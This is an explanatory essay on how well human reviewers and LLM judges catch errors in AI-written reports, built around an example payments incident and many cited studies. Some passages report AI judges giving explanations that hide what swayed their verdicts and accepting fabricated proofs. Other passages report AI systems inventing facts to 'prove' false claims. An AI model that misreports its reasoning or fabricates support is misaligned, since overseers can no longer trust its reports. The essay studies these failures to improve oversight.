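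Lewis's argument also requires each witness to have some credibility. If witnesses are just as likely to tell a story when it is false as when it is true, each report has a strength of 1 to 1, and the odds stay the same no matter how many reports there are.

Coherence is not a dependable guide to truth, even when the reports are independent and credible. No way of ranking accounts by coherence always puts the more probable account first, even if the accounts start out equally probable and their sources are equally reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a version of this result in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), as did Erik Olsson in *Against Coherence* (2005).

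An account with three claims shows why. Let *a*₀ be the initial probability that all three are true, *a*₁ that exactly one is false, *a*₂ that exactly two are false and *a*₃ that all three are false. A separate source reports each claim. Let *x* be the chance that a source reports a false claim, divided by the chance that it reports a true one, so that *x* is ¼ for reports that favour a claim 4 to 1. After all three reports, the probability that the whole account is true is

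*a*₀ ÷ (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³)

Here are two invented accounts:

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Probability after 2-to-1 reports | Probability after 10-to-1 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 31% | 77% |
| Account B | 10% | 15% | 75% | 0% | 28% | 82% |

Account A is more probable than account B if the sources are weak, but less probable if they are strong. Strong sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in account A. But coherence depends only on how the claims relate to each other, so a ranking by coherence has to be the same for weak and strong sources, and will therefore be wrong for one of them.

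The proofs rule out a ranking that works in every case, but coherence may still be a useful sign in many. A reviewer needs to know how reliable and how independent the sources are before deciding how much weight to give it.

### An account with one author

A single AI system wrote every sentence in the payments report, so their agreement is not like that of Lewis's witnesses. If the system added the minutes-after claim because the diagnosis needed it, it would have written the claim whether or not it was true, so the claim has a strength of 1 to 1, like a copied report.

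A contradiction is still informative when there is only one author, because it shows that at least one sentence is false. The false sentence may be a minor slip in a report whose diagnosis is right, but contradictions are probably more common when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose that 99% of the system's reports with a correct diagnosis contain no contradictions, compared with 90% of those with a wrong diagnosis. Finding a contradiction then counts against the diagnosis by 10 to 1, while finding none favours it by only 1.1 to 1. A reviewer should therefore give a contradiction much more weight than the absence of one.

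The strength of the evidence for an account depends on how many separate sources lie behind it, not how many authors. If the AI system took the installation time from the server log and the recovery time from the card company's records, its report contains two pieces of evidence that could have conflicted. A chart of errors on an engineer's screen may seem to confirm the log, but if the chart's data comes from the log, a wrong clock on the server would make both wrong.

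### Rating items before the whole

A reviewer can guard against these problems by rating each claim before reading the whole account and by writing down where each claim comes from. This works best if a colleague or a program first takes the claims out of the report and shuffles them, so that the reviewer doesn't see the diagnosis. For the payments report, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Support, before reading the diagnosis |
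|---|---|---|
| Payments recovered after 15:10 | Card company's records | Strong |
| Errors began minutes after the update | None given | None |
| Engineers installed the update at 14:00 | Server log | Strong |
| Engineers removed the update at 15:10 | Server log | Strong |

In the finished report, three well-supported sentences surround the minutes-after claim. The table lets the reviewer see that this claim has no source and that the other three claims don't supply one. The two claims from the server log count as separate evidence only as far as the log is reliable.

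All the students in Holyoak and Simon's experiments rated the points in advance, but their ratings still shifted later. They also remembered their original ratings as closer to their later views than they really were. The reviewer therefore needs to keep the first ratings in writing. If a rating changes after the reviewer has read the full report, the reviewer should be able to name the new evidence that changed it, not just say that the item fits the diagnosis.

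Judging item by item may also produce recency effects, which Qiao and Lagnado found in people who revised their overall estimate of guilt after every item. A reviewer can avoid this repeated revision by rating only how well the source supports each claim and leaving the overall verdict until the end. Two reviewers could also go through the claims in opposite orders and compare their ratings. None of these experiments tested whether such a procedure helps reviewers catch more false claims.

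## How often human reviewers catch errors in AI output

Researchers can measure how often people catch an AI system's mistakes by planting mistakes in its output. In several such experiments, people missed more than half of the planted mistakes, even when the researchers paid for right answers or the people had long professional experience. It is harder to say why, because many of them did not know enough to catch the error or had little reason to check, and none of the experiments below varied how well an error fitted the account around it.

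### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

In the largest of these experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) gave people seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

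People could consult or ignore a chatbot on the same page. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 people, who could use the chatbot, got 71.0% right when the researchers had set it to answer correctly and 31.5% right when they had set it to answer incorrectly. These people opened the chatbot for just over half the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time.

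Some of those errors would have happened without the chatbot, since people without it got more than half the puzzles wrong. Setting the chatbot to give wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, but people opened it for only 52.8% of those puzzles. If it had no effect when they left it closed, it lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points when they opened it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So most of the people who adopted a wrong answer would probably have got that puzzle wrong on their own.

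Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments and pooled the results, for a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a puzzle. When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject an answer would be right to overrule it in both cases, and so would catch about 27% of the errors.

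Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny, and they count every adopted wrong answer as a case of it. But they would also count someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem and still arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents.

People's confidence poorly predicted whether they had caught the errors. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

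### Payment, feedback and time

The third experiment is the most useful for telling apart the causes of a miss. Shaw and Nave offered about half of 450 people $0.20 and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. The others got neither payment nor feedback. The table covers only the puzzles for which people consulted the chatbot. Overruling a wrong answer counts as a hit and overruling a right one as a false alarm, and d′ is calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates.

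| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

People given payment and feedback overruled fewer of the chatbot's right answers, so they had become better at telling right from wrong, not just more suspicious. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 64.2% of them got the right answer, compared with 42.4% of the others. Many people could evidently solve more puzzles than they had bothered to, so a good part of the original misses came from not checking.

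The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback did more, and even with both, people followed 58% of the wrong answers they had asked for. Feedback also reveals that the chatbot is often wrong, which is a good reason to stop trusting it. A reviewer at the online shop seldom gets such feedback, because weeks may pass before anyone learns that an approved diagnosis was false.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answer (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit), but it lowered the share who solved a puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. When people under the time limit rejected the chatbot's wrong answer, they gave another wrong answer more often than the right one. A rushed reviewer may likewise sense that a diagnosis is wrong and then approve a different wrong one.

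These rates may not carry over to ordinary work, where AI systems are usually wrong much less than half the time. Rare errors give reviewers less reason to stay alert, so they could catch a smaller share of them. But professionals have more at stake than $0.20, which could make them check more carefully.

### Doctors and medical students

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional medical sources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three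 of the six cases.

About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Three doctors who did not know each physician's group scored the work on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Statistical adjustment widened the gaps to 14.0 points for the score and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis.

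Those averages include the three cases in which the second group also got unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on these, the second group's first choice was right in about 62% of the flawed cases, or 54% using the adjusted gap. That is much better than the people with the puzzles did, but the estimate is rough because each group had 22 physicians.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from the second group missing out on good advice in those three cases rather than from the bad advice they got. The trial also cannot show whether the course on AI helped, because everybody took it. Physicians had twelve and a half minutes per case, and one who accepted a wrong diagnosis may not have known better or may not have opened a textbook to check.

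Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made students significantly less accurate than those who received none, while the correct explanations did not make them significantly more accurate.

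Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) add in their editorial on this trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, that the 25 questions were in the style of the US medical licensing exam and that the students had not begun clinical training. Students given misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong, so they had little sense of when to seek advice. Beginners can't easily refute a convincing explanation of a disease they have barely studied, so lack of knowledge could account for most of this result.

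Radiologists, in contrast, had the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category on a standard scale for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

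| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As in the physicians' trial, these gaps reflect both the harm of a wrong suggestion and the benefit of a right one. Inexperienced radiologists may have needed the help, but the most experienced ones knew how to read a mammogram and still misread more than half of these.

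The AI suggested only a category, so good prose cannot explain the result. Large numbers of people can follow a wrong AI system even when it gives no fluent explanation or coherent story. Some reviewers who approve a false, well-written report might therefore have approved the same diagnosis stated in a single line.

### Long answers and tired reviewers

The experiments so far involved short answers or single cases. *Plausibility as Failure* comes closer to reviewing whole documents, and found that errors became harder to identify as the language improved. But it is a very small study. Three members of the research team judged four chatbots' answers to 23 questions, and two colleagues then analysed their judgments. The researchers did not count the errors or calculate what share the reviewers caught.

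In the last round of one study, researchers asked chatbots about things that did not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. One chatbot said the charter was adopted in May 2025. Another correctly said there was no such charter, but then listed the changes UNESCO had made in this field. None of the three reviewers reported the problem with the second answer. Its first statement was right and the list stayed on topic, which may have satisfied them.

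The same reviewers also overlooked errors that clashed with the rest of an answer, so consistency with the surrounding text may not fully explain why they missed the earlier error. One first-round question was about a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with mid-May as the only possible travel time. One chatbot recommended three cherry blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. The researchers say that reviewers rarely reported misplaced information like this and had trouble spotting contradictions in general.

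The reviewers more likely missed this kind of contradiction because they were no longer reading closely than because they didn't know the facts, since a reader can find it without looking anything up. Fit with the rest of the answer doesn't explain the misses either. The reviewers tended to give higher marks to long answers and to answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant. Three reviewers gave one answer about a train journey the lowest, middle and highest marks.

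Both the reviewers and the analysts said the mental load was overwhelming. The first-round form asked them to score each answer on a long list of criteria, and they often confused the criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when they wanted more detail. The researchers cut the questions from ten to seven to six over the three rounds and replaced the scores with a simple report of errors. Because the questions, the forms and the reviewers' experience all changed together, the study can't show which change made a difference. It does suggest that a long checklist can use up attention that a reviewer needs for the text.

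### Why these results do not isolate fit

None of these studies compares an error that fits the surrounding details with an equally checkable one that does not. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave the tempting wrong answer, so we don't know how many people would have accepted a wrong answer with no appeal, such as a price of 37 cents for the ball. Teng and colleagues made all their misleading explanations plausible. The radiologists had no story to judge. Wen and colleagues found that people caught a smaller share of errors after RLHF, and Zhu and colleagues found a drop among LLM raters after rewriting justifications. Both findings concern how a model presents an answer, not how well one false detail fits the others.

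People rely on AI more when checking is harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. A fair comparison therefore has to keep both kinds of error equally easy to check.

A new version of the physicians' trial could do this by showing every physician a laboratory result that rules out ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis. Some physicians would see patient symptoms that match the diagnosis, and others would see symptoms that conflict with it.

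Tests of how often reviewers catch errors should also hold tone constant. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. If a conversational tone increases trust even in ridiculous claims, it probably makes people more lenient about everything, not just errors that fit the story.

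### Warnings and labels

The simplest countermeasure is to warn people that the AI system makes mistakes. A June 2026 research review found that such warnings had weak and mixed effects, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026). The review covered chatbots that organisations such as hospitals, banks and employers use to give people information.

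The review separates four things a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, whether the check succeeds, and whether they then act differently. Most studies measured only how far people relied on the AI system, so they could not show at which step a warning failed.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the steps matter. Suppose reviewers doubt 60% of false claims, check half of those they doubt, find the error in 70% of their checks, and reject the claim in 90% of the cases where they find one. The hit rate is

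0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.19

or 19%. A warning that raises doubt from 60% to 80% raises the hit rate only to 25%, because people still check just half of what they doubt. If reviewers instead had to check every claim, doubtful or not, and did it equally well, the hit rate would be 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

Reviewers miss errors for three reasons, which mostly affect different steps of the review. When a claim fits the story, they don't doubt it. Neglect stops them from checking it, and lack of knowledge makes the check fail. A general warning that AI reports can contain errors is meant to make reviewers doubt, but it doesn't tell them which sentence to doubt. A reviewer who has read the warning may look hard at the odd-looking sentences in the payments report and still pass over the minutes-after claim.

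More specific labels seem more promising. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture in which labels marked possible errors and omissions in AI-generated text. The labels could direct people's attention to parts that needed a closer look without making the work less efficient. They help only if whoever adds them can tell where errors might be. At the shop, a program could label every claim in the report that has no log entry attached. It would then label the "minutes after" claim, however natural it sounds.

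### What the count of court cases leaves out

Outside experiments, nobody knows how many errors there were to catch. Damien Charlotin's list of 2,334 court cases with invented material shows that many AI errors get through, since in each case somebody filed the document before anyone exposed the invention. Looking up a case is quick and takes little legal skill, so most of the people who filed these documents probably hadn't checked them.

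The list can't show how good courts and opposing lawyers are at catching invented cases. The number of errors caught is the total number of errors times the hit rate, and many combinations give the same result:

| If the hit rate is | Errors caught | Errors in total | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,334 | 2,457 | 123 |
| 50% | 2,334 | 4,668 | 2,334 |
| 10% | 2,334 | 23,340 | 21,006 |

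For simplicity, the table treats each case as one error. Growth in the list is just as hard to interpret. If the list doubled in a year, lawyers might be citing twice as many invented cases, or judges might be checking citations twice as often.

Caught errors are a poor sample of all errors. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 documents that cite an invented case and another 1,000 that cite a real case for a point it does not support. If courts catch 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, a list of caught errors will contain 900 invented cases and 200 misused ones. A reader of the list would conclude that invented cases are more than four times as common, when both are equally common. If courts then introduced automatic checks that each cited case exists, they would catch the remaining 100 invented cases but none of the remaining 800 misused ones.

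The shop has the same problem if it judges its reviewers by the errors they report. A reviewer who has flagged 30 incorrect times in a year may look thorough, but the shop can't tell from that count how many false diagnoses the reviewer approved. To calculate a hit rate, it would need to know how many false claims were in the reports. This is why researchers who study peer review sometimes plant errors in a manuscript before sending it out.

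## Using an AI system as the reviewer

An AI system can review every report the shop produces, cheaply and at any hour. But like a human reviewer, it may approve a false report because the report's parts fit together. In published tests, LLM judges catch anywhere from almost none to about 90% of errors, depending on the judge, the task and who wrote the text.

### How an LLM judge works

The user gives an LLM judge a text, or several texts to compare, along with criteria such as accuracy or clarity. The user can also supply a reference, such as a correct answer. The judge returns a score, a ranking or a label like "correct", and often an explanation. This outline comes from *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people have adopted LLM judges faster than they have tested them.

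Some instructions separate truth from coherence. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes one prompt for scoring factuality from 1 to 5 and another for scoring coherence. The payments report with the minutes-after claim should score high on coherence and low on factuality. However, Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which LLMs followed their own interpretation of the criteria and mixed up qualities such as fluency and relevance. If a judge mixes up coherence and factuality too, it will give a coherent report a high score for both.

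An AI judge's verdict can also depend on how it is asked for. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges score two answers separately and also choose between them directly. The judges often chose the answer they had scored lower. Most became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning, though some of the strongest were just as consistent or more so.

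A judge can inspect an answer, checking whether each step follows from the others, or it can solve the problem itself and compare the results. For the payments report, inspection means comparing the sentences with each other, and solving means working out a timeline from the log. Inspection can expose the 15:30 claim but not the minutes-after claim.

### What inspection lets through

LLM judges sometimes fill in a missing step in an argument instead of flagging it. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), an AI-written solution drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule needed to connect them. A formal logic program rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. A judge could do the same with a report that said only "the update went in at 14:00 and payments failed, so the update caused the failure", by assuming that the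 errors started after the update.

In *C2-Faith* (2026), the model o4-mini checked reasoning in which researchers had altered a step. It tended to write that the step "does not follow" or contradicted something earlier when it caught the alteration, but wrote phrases like "a valid next step" when it missed it. It did better on steps with concrete mathematical content than on steps made up mostly of connecting phrases, perhaps because the concrete ones gave it something to calculate.

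A request with a false premise can mislead a judge too. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well LLMs grade university mathematics, includes a problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Some AI systems "proved" it by inventing algebraic facts. Human graders gave these proofs 0, but nearly all the leading AI judges gave them 0.9 out of 1. When an AI system correctly refuted a false statement, some judges marked it down for not following instructions. So if the shop asks for a report on "how the update caused the failure", its judge may mark down a report that says the update did not cause it.

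AI judges seem to make more mistakes by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the errors of its three best small judges were wrong answers they had accepted. But that share depends partly on how many of the answers are wrong. If two thirds are wrong, a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones will make twice as many false acceptances as false rejections. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared a cheap proof checker with the stronger model GPT-5.4. They disagreed on 17 solutions, and the researchers sided with GPT-5.4 on 13. In ten of those 13, the cheap checker had accepted a proof that left out an important step.

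### How the writer affects the judge

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what makes errors easy or hard for a judge to catch. Fifteen models, most of them small and all now outdated, answered 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all fifteen without seeing the answer key.

The judges caught a smaller share of errors when the model writing the answers was stronger. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors in answers by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% in answers by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder questions can't explain this drop, because the researchers used only questions that every writing model had got wrong at least once. The same pattern appeared with a larger judge and with two judges that reasoned at length before each verdict. Zhu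 and colleagues also found, in their work on error verifiability, that raters have more difficulty spotting the mistakes of strong models.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to differences in the mistakes that weak and strong writers make. In one example, two people each pick one of the first six prime numbers at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. Strong writers more often make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Among 98,782 wrong answers classified by an LLM, contradictions, basic slips and missing final answers became rarer as writers got stronger.

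This is roughly what we would expect if consistency reassures judges, but the consistent errors were also harder to check. A judge may have to solve the problem to find an overlooked case, but can find a contradiction just by reading the answer.

If the judge catches a smaller share of a stronger writer's errors, more errors do not necessarily get through, because the stronger writer makes fewer. But review can narrow the gap between writers, since the judge removes a larger share of the weaker writer's errors. In the study, filtering by the judge GPT-4o cut one model's lead over a smaller one from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points on fairly easy mathematics problems.

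### How difficulty affects the judge

On easier problems, the judges mainly raised fewer false alarms. The share of errors they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty, except that the two judges that reasoned at length caught more on easy problems. False alarms seem to occur because judges often solve the problem themselves, even without being told to, and reject a correct answer when it disagrees with their own wrong one. On hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it had rejected a correct answer.

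A judge that checks answers against its own can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options, the right answer is C, and the judge picks A. It rejects every answer of C, so its accuracy on right answers is 0%. If the wrong answers are split evenly between A and B, it accepts A and rejects B, so its accuracy on wrong answers is 50%. The average of the two is 25%, whereas guessing would average 50%. Judges did fall below 50% on some of the hardest reasoning questions.

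A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where models that solved more problems were also better judges. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' average accuracy levelled off at around 65%. On easy problems, some judges that could solve nearly everything still differed a lot in how well they spotted other models' mistakes. The shop therefore can't assume that a model good at diagnosing failures is also good at reviewing diagnoses.

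### Reasons that leave out the real cause

An AI judge's explanation of its verdict may leave out what influenced it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They attached an invented label to each text, such as a supposed date or type of author, and swapped the labels within each pair. With date labels on the factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs under one arrangement and 42% under the other. Gemini's rate shifted by 16 percentage points. Neither model mentioned a label in its reasons, and both praised qualities like clarity instead.

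*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. Again, most judges hardly ever mentioned the labels. On factual questions, however, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, and the date labels still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. A date can be a fair reason to prefer one factual answer, since old information may be outdated. But date labels also shifted verdicts on stories, where the date is a poor reason for a preference, and the judges almost never mentioned that influence.

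Although these labels have nothing to do with how well a claim fits an account, they show that a judge's stated reasons aren't a reliable guide to why it approved a report. A judge that accepts the minutes-after claim because it sounds right may still write that the timeline is "accurate and well supported".

One remedy is to have the AI reviewer record its evidence before it gives a verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small models as judges of paired summaries that said the same thing in different words. The judges first saw misleading labels and then the true ones. With ordinary instructions, they changed their verdict in 76–85% of cases, and adding a list of criteria hardly helped. When they had to write notes with supporting quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed only 5–22% of their verdicts. This shows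 that the judges became more consistent, but not that they caught more false claims. The researchers gave no margins of error.

### Human mistakes in machines

An AI reviewer would be a more useful partner for a person if its mistakes were different from human ones. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on 383 logic problems designed to trigger a predictable human fallacy. They illustrate the kind of fallacy with a card puzzle:

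- Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

In earlier research, 60% of people said that Mary must have an ace. She might not have one, because Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is true. According to the theory behind the test, people notice that the king matches the first possibility and drop the second too soon. A reviewer would make the same mistake by treating errors after 14:00 as proof that the update caused them, when a full disk could have caused them too.

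The models gave a logically correct answer to 40.6% of the problems on average, and those that users rated more highly did no better than the rest. But the higher a model's rating, the larger the share of its wrong answers that tended to match the predicted human fallacy. This correlation was moderate (0.36, where 1 is perfect). Richardson and colleagues chose only problems that tempt people into fallacies, and the newest models they tested date from early 2025. Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced the fallacies for most of the models, as it often does for people.

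The results for the conjunction fallacy depend heavily on the wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked the model Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 answers to the original version of the task and wrong in all 500 answers to an edited version. It may have learned the answer to a famous question without learning the rule behind it. Remembering the Linda problem, the classic test of this fallacy, can also distort a model's reasoning. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o1, using a version of the puzzle whose description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement.

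Other models still make the conjunction error on the original Linda problem. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six models showed the same bias as people, and some, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, showed it more strongly. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) found that older models often chose a coherent story over the more probable answer.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, found a similar weakness in probability puzzles more generally. Eight models got 96% of standard problems right but only 59% of counterintuitive ones. They did worse when the researchers disguised a well-known puzzle, and worse again when the question contained a misleading suggestion. A payments report is unlikely to resemble any famous puzzle, so a judge's score on the well-known versions is weak evidence of how it will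 handle such a report.

### Finding errors in papers and proofs

Scientific papers are closer to what a reviewer reads, because they are long, well written and mostly correct. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had admitted. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to add errors that undermined a main claim to papers accepted by a leading AI conference, producing 713 test cases. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in AI-written answers to competition mathematics problems.

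Google researchers tested their Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on 29 of the mathematics and computer science errors in SPOT (*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026). PAT divides a paper into parts, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, then combines and checks the findings.

| Test | Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarms |
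|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, all 91 errors | o3 | 21% | 94% of its flags matched no known error |
| FLAWS, ten guesses per paper | GPT-5 | 39% | About 96% of guesses missed the added error |
| Hard2Verify, single steps | GPT-5 | 79% | 6% of correct steps |
| Hard2Verify, single steps | Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% of correct steps |
| Hard2Verify, single steps | GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% of correct steps |
| SPOT, 29 errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | No figure given |
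| SPOT, 29 errors | PAT | 90% | No figure given |

The Hard2Verify rates in the table are calculated from two published averages. Let *m* be the ordinary mean of a judge's accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect steps, and *h* their harmonic mean, which falls when the two are far apart. The two accuracies are then

*m* ± √(*m*(*m* − *h*))

For GPT-5, *m* is 0.865 and *h* is 0.858, which gives 94% and 79%. We can't tell from the averages which figure belongs to the incorrect steps. In the table, we assume it is the lower one, because Pandit and colleagues report that weak judges accept nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues also count a step as wrong if it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. A judge that checks only whether each step follows from the last would miss all of those steps.

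The false-alarm figures for SPOT and FLAWS are shares of the flags, not of the true claims, which nobody counted. They still show how much work a judge creates for the person reading its output. Someone using o3 on SPOT would have had to read about 16 flags for each known error it found. Some of the other flags may have pointed to real errors that the papers' authors never admitted, though Son and colleagues thought this unlikely.

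The rise from 21% to 90% on SPOT is an unfair measure of progress because Jayaram and colleagues used only one kind of error and graded more generously. The papers date from 2024 or later, so a 2026 model's training data may also include their retraction notices. Comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro alone with PAT is fairer, because PAT used the same model. In one case, Gemini alone accepted a false claim in a paper on abstract spaces, while PAT disproved it with a counterexample.

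### Errors that judges share

A second judge adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two judges misses 30% of false claims. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the second misses 80% of what the first misses, both miss 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, not much less than the 30% that one judge misses alone.

The SPOT results show this happening between runs of a single model. One run of o3 caught 18.4% of the errors by one measure, and four runs together caught 37.8%. If the misses had been independent, four runs would have caught

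1 − (1 − 0.184)⁴ = 56%

Four runs caught more errors than one run did, but o3 repeatedly missed some errors. More runs also produce more false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including the serious one. After ten runs, a person would have to read about 100 suggestions to find one real error.

Different models can share blind spots too, especially if they learned from similar text. The minutes-after claim would seem plausible to any model trained on many reports of software failures. Zhou and colleagues mention a study by Lu and colleagues, which found that checking answers with a model from a different family was particularly effective. The fallacy results suggest this remedy is limited, because models from many companies made the same human-like mistakes. A person reviewing the judge's verdict might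 make them too.

A judge may also prefer its own text. *The Silent Judge* cites 2024 research that found this preference and linked it to models recognising their own style. In its own experiment, however, judges favoured texts labelled as human over those labelled as AI-written, so the preference seems to come from the text and not from knowing its source. FLAWS gives no clear sign that models overlook their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 of the 713 errors and came last of five models at finding them, but GPT-5 wrote the other 265 and came first.

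### Where AI reviewers do better than people

AI reviewers can find errors that experts have missed. Two computer science conferences, one on theory and one on machine learning, offered authors a review by PAT, an AI system, before they submitted their papers. One author said it found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". In a survey, 11.6% of respondents at the theory conference and 35.4% at the machine learning conference said PAT had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Only 56% and 65%, respectively, said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. PAT reviewed over 4,700 papers but only 857 people responded, so satisfied authors may be overrepresented.

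LLMs also do well at spotting mistakes in short questions. In *Who Detects Better?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five LLMs were generally more accurate than 251 people on 346 questions containing a mistake, but were weaker where the task required reasoning. Breadth of knowledge probably helps the LLMs, since few people know enough to spot errors in every subject.

Human review is also slow. Hard2Verify required more than 500 hours of expert work on its 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of checks. Few organisations could spend that long reviewing ordinary documents, so the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer is often a hurried person or no reviewer.

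### Setting up a judge

A reference answer is the most useful thing to give a judge. Earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite found that a judge's performance depends heavily on whether it could answer the question itself, and a reference makes up for what it doesn't know. For the payments report, the reference could be a short list of times that a person or program has taken from the log. The judge then only has to compare "minutes after" with 13:20 and 14:00. If the reference is wrong, the judge will reject true reports and approve false ones, so somebody has to check the reference first.

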